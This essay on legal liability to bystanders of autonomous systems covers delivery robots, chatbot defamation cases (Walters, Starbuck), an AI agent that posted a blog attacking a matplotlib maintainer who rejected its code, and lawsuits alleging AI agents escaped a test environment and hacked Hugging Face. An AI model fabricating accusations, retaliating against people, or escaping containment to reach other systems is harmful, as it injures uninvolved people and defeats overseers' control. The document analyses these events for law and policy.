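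Insurance should be enough to cover a serious injury, since a bystander cannot check a company's finances before its machine hits her. The Pennsylvania bill required only $100,000 of coverage, and one long hospital stay in the United States can cost more than that. California requires driverless car companies to show they can pay $5 million.

Limits on scale matter most while the risk is uncertain, because one error can affect many robots at once, as in Coco's pile-up in Chicago. San Francisco's limit of nine robots is the clearest example, and the 1st Ward's refusal to expand is another. Neither Pennsylvania's law nor California's 2023 decision capped the number of machines. A sensible cap would rise as a company's safety record improved, which would let safe services grow while reducing the number of people an unsafe one could injure before anyone noticed.

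Finally, someone must be able to stop the machines quickly. California's freeway ban is the best example, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes another power, which lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area during an incident. Pennsylvania's bill required PennDOT to give a company notice and the chance of a hearing before revoking its authorization. That protects the company from an arbitrary decision, but the hearing can take place after the robots have stopped. A mistaken stop would lose the company some deliveries, which is much less serious than the injury a pedestrian could suffer while the regulator waits.

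## Chatbots and software agents that harm people who never used them

A person can be a bystander to software, just as a pedestrian is to a delivery robot. Software can harm someone who never used it through what it writes about her, or by breaking into a computer system she relies on. A regulator can order delivery robots off a pavement because it can find out where they are and who owns them, but a person harmed by software may not know that it was running.

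### A false accusation in Georgia

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that falsely linked Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, to embezzlement.

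Riehl was unusually hard to fool. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that he sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up, and was using a version whose data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

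Cason's first ground was that the output did not defame Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also had good reasons of his own to doubt the output.

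The second ground was fault. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, and Judge Cason agreed. He therefore had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and he could not. Cason also found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned its users about them. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. In her view, this would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took.

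Finally, Walters could not recover any damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which Georgia requires for punitive damages.

### What a warning does for the person described

The warnings helped OpenAI on both defamatory meaning and fault, although Walters never saw them. They can protect someone like him only if the chatbot's user takes them seriously. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may not spend 90 minutes checking the answer, and the applicant may never learn why she was turned down.

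A general warning also applies equally to true and false answers, so readers cannot use it to work out which ones to doubt. Readers who took it to mean they should believe nothing the chatbot says would have no use for it, yet OpenAI sells it partly as a source of information. A newspaper that called an innocent man a thief could not escape liability by printing "this paper may contain errors" on every page.

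Still, the result in this case seems right. Defamation law protects people's reputations, and Walters's reputation did not suffer, because the only reader, Riehl, did not believe the accusation. Similarly, a pedestrian whom a car narrowly misses may have a good complaint about the driving but has no injury for a court to compensate. The decision does not establish that a company can always defeat a stranger's claim by warning its users. If Riehl had believed the accusation and Walters had lost his job over it, the warnings would not have helped Walters.

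The most important later American case is Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of serious crimes, including sexual assault. In July 2026 Google lost a bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the suit continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

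Actual malice is an obstacle for Starbuck too. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving it, which relies on a chatbot's alleged disclosures about its own maker. These are weak evidence on their own, because a chatbot that fabricates crimes could have fabricated the disclosures as well. A complaint is better evidence, because a company that has been told its chatbot keeps accusing someone of a particular crime can no longer say it did not know. Starbuck says he made such a complaint to Google.

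A Munich court has gone further, ruling that the AI summaries Google shows with its search results are the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google is challenging the decision (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). If the ruling stands, people in Germany will have a much easier claim than Walters had, at least against a company that shows the false statement to everyone who searches for their name.

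### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, used an account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small change that would make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice.

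The post used his record as a contributor to argue that he was a hypocrite who feared competition. It stayed on the public internet, where an employer might find it or another AI system might treat it as a source.

#### Who ran it

The person who ran the agent, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, later contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous. In the part of the explanation that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts. It had its own accounts and a virtual machine isolated from the operator's personal data, so the operator had taken some care to protect themselves.

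By this account, the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The file that set its personality contained instructions to hold strong opinions, to push back if anyone tried to intimidate it, and, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant. The operator said they had supervised the agent little, had not ordered the attack, and had not read the post before it went up.

Nobody has independently confirmed any of this, and an anonymous person has an obvious motive to blame the software. But the operator is responsible even if they didn't order the attack, because giving an agent a combative personality and a blog, and then not checking what it publishes, is careless and could foreseeably hurt a stranger.

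#### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have required the agent to get approval before it published anything about a named person. This would have taken a few minutes a week. The operator could also have switched the agent off as soon as the post appeared, but left it running for another six days and did not explain why.

The companies that supplied the language models had less control, because the operator switched between several models and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A company could still have trained its model not to write personal attacks on private people, regardless of the rest of the job. GitHub, which hosted the code and the agent's account, could suspend the account after a complaint, but by then people had read and copied the post. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so its developers had no central way to shut the agent down.

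Shambaugh couldn't turn the agent off either. He could close the request and publish his own account, and he did both. He writes well and the story attracted a lot of attention, so his side is now easy to find. If the agent had written about someone without an audience, people might have found only the agent's version.

#### Finding the person responsible

A witness can photograph the number on a delivery robot, but Shambaugh had only an account name, and he heard from the operator only because the operator chose to write. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts if a human sets them up, supplies an email address and takes responsibility for what they do, but GitHub does not show strangers who that human is.

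In the United States, he could have sued an unknown defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over its records. Courts usually require evidence that the claim could succeed before they identify an anonymous speaker. Much of the post was probably opinion, which is not defamatory, so he might have spent thousands of dollars without learning the defendant's name. Even if the court had granted the order, the records might have contained only a disposable email address.

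It would be better for sites to verify a responsible person for each automated account and keep the name private unless a court asks for it. They could also publish an address for contacting that person, just as a robot's phone number lets people contact its operator. A hack could expose honest people who wanted to stay anonymous, and people could still run agents on their own websites. But this arrangement would cover the large sites where most strangers are likely to meet an agent.

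The technology site Ars Technica soon covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot, which made up plausible quotations because his blog blocks AI systems and it could not open the page. He asked for a correction, and Ars Technica published a statement admitting that AI had fabricated the quotations. He got this quickly because the publisher was identifiable and had an editor and a reputation to protect.

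### The suit to stop more capable models

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and to bar AI systems from conducting or directing such research on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

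Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harm it says has already happened. It says that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. The owners of the affected systems were bystanders in much the same way as Shambaugh.

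The plaintiffs' larger claim is that the companies are exposing the whole public to risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and permanent loss of control. They quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

If the risk is anywhere near that size, it is far above what regulators allow in other industries. A 1 per cent chance over ten years of a catastrophe that kills everyone would give each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it each year, ten times the limit that Britain's HSE sets for the public. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and "really badly" need not mean that everyone dies, so this calculation cannot give the true risk. But regulators would not let a chemical company keep building a plant if its chief executive gave such a figure for it.

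Even people who use ChatGPT are bystanders to this risk, because the terms they accepted do not cover the next model or what it might do to people who never log in. The executives face the danger too, unlike those of a company that tests its cars in somebody else's district, but they stand to gain far more than most of the people exposed.

#### The companies' response

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed an answer in court by the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

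In an earlier suit, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. It resumed training in October. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a White House accord that asks for outside safety checks, though EconoTimes points out that the accord has no mandatory timetable or penalties.

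#### Legal obstacles

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reports that lawyers have urged caution about suits that try to stop AI before a disaster. Plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue, and under California's unfair competition law a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups suing say they had to divert resources from other work. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted staff time spent countering a harmful practice as such a loss, provided the organisation did not spend it merely to bring a lawsuit.

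The plaintiffs must also show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. No statute forbids building a more capable model, so the plaintiffs rely partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. Courts first used it against problems such as blocked roads and foul water, but they have also applied it to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. In that case, however, children had already been living with the paint for decades. Judges are much more reluctant to forbid something because of what it may do later, and they usually want to know how and roughly when the harm will happen.

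To enforce the requested order, a judge would also have to decide what counts as "more capable" when a model improves at chemistry and gets worse at chess. The order would bind five developers and leave their rivals in China and elsewhere free to continue. California judges can also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and this one comes close. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on a network connected to the internet, would be far easier to justify and enforce, but it would do little about the risks that worry the plaintiffs most.

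The state's own case looks stronger because the state does not have to show that it lost money, and it can point to a victim, a date and a cause. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI for the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while experimenting with models that it knew could hack, used a flawed test environment, and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.

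If this is true, it closely resembles Uber's decision to test in Tempe with the Volvo's emergency braking switched off. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody can measure how dangerous a model is with all its safeguards on. That is a good reason to remove them inside a sealed environment, as a carmaker may disable the brakes on a closed course, but the company then has a heavy responsibility to make sure the environment is sealed.

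### How these cases compare with a collision

| | Car or sidewalk robot | Chatbot falsehood | Anonymous agent | Future advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company or operator foresee the harm? | Usually, from the place and the traffic | In general yes, but rarely who or what | Yes, if the agent can publish unchecked | The companies say so themselves, but not how or when |
| Can the victim trace it? | Usually, if the machine stays or has a number | Only if she hears about the answer | She knows the account but perhaps not the person | Perhaps not, if many companies' models are involved |
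| How many people can one fault hurt? | Those near the machines | Anyone people ask about | Anyone the agent writes about | Possibly everyone |
| What can repair it? | Medical care and money | Correction, and money for losses | Removal, correction and a name to sue | Little, so prevention matters most |

Foreseeability can weaken a person's legal claim over what a chatbot said about them. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would sometimes invent facts about people, but not that it would accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement. Liability for defamation tends to depend on what the defendant knew about the particular statement, at least when the plaintiff is a public figure. Accident law is more favorable to bystanders. A company that knows its robots sometimes reverse into people cannot avoid liability by saying it did not expect to hit that particular person.

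A person falsely described by a chatbot may not know it, as someone hit by a car would, because the answer appears on a stranger's screen and may disappear when the stranger closes the window. The next person to ask may get a different answer. If a chatbot answered a billion questions about named people in a year and one answer in a million contained a false accusation of crime, it would make 1,000 false accusations, and most of the people accused would never hear of them. Only the company that runs the chatbot has the records needed to estimate such a rate.

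The remedies differ most for the largest harms. Money can pay for a broken shoulder, and a published correction can repair some of the damage to a reputation. But according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic has told investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the entire insurance industry can underwrite. A promise to compensate is worth very little if nobody could honour it, which is a reason to act in advance, even though courts find that harder. This reasoning supports legislation or a regulator's licence more clearly than it supports this lawsuit.

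### What the EU requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act gives some rights to people who deal with an AI system or face a decision made with one. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's duties. However, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the transparency rules in Article 50 mostly kept their original date.

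| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
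| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the extra four months allowed for marking content. The rules have exceptions, notably for the police.

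The duty to disclose the use of AI on emotions and biometric traits helps bystanders in the ordinary sense the most. A shop that uses cameras to judge how its visitors feel must tell them so, including those who didn't come to buy anything. They can then leave, though this is less practical at a railway station, where people have trains to catch.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit or welfare benefits. The employer is the user of screening software, and the applicant is closer to a bystander because she doesn't choose it and may never see it. She will be told about the software and will be able to ask for a clear explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects her. That right has little practical force until December 2027, when the rules on which systems count as high-risk take effect. For AI built into products such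 as lifts and surgical robots, the high-risk duties don't apply until August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

Article 50 would hardly have helped Walters. It would have made sure Riehl knew he was using a chatbot, which he already knew, and it gives no rights to the person a chatbot describes. European data protection law is more useful to that person because it lets people demand that a company correct inaccurate information about them, although a language model is harder to correct than a database.

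Shambaugh would have gained little more from Article 50. He already knew he was dealing with a machine. He needed to know whose it was, and the article does not require anyone to tell him. Its duty to label published text also covers only people who use AI professionally, so it would not have applied if the operator was a hobbyist running an experiment.
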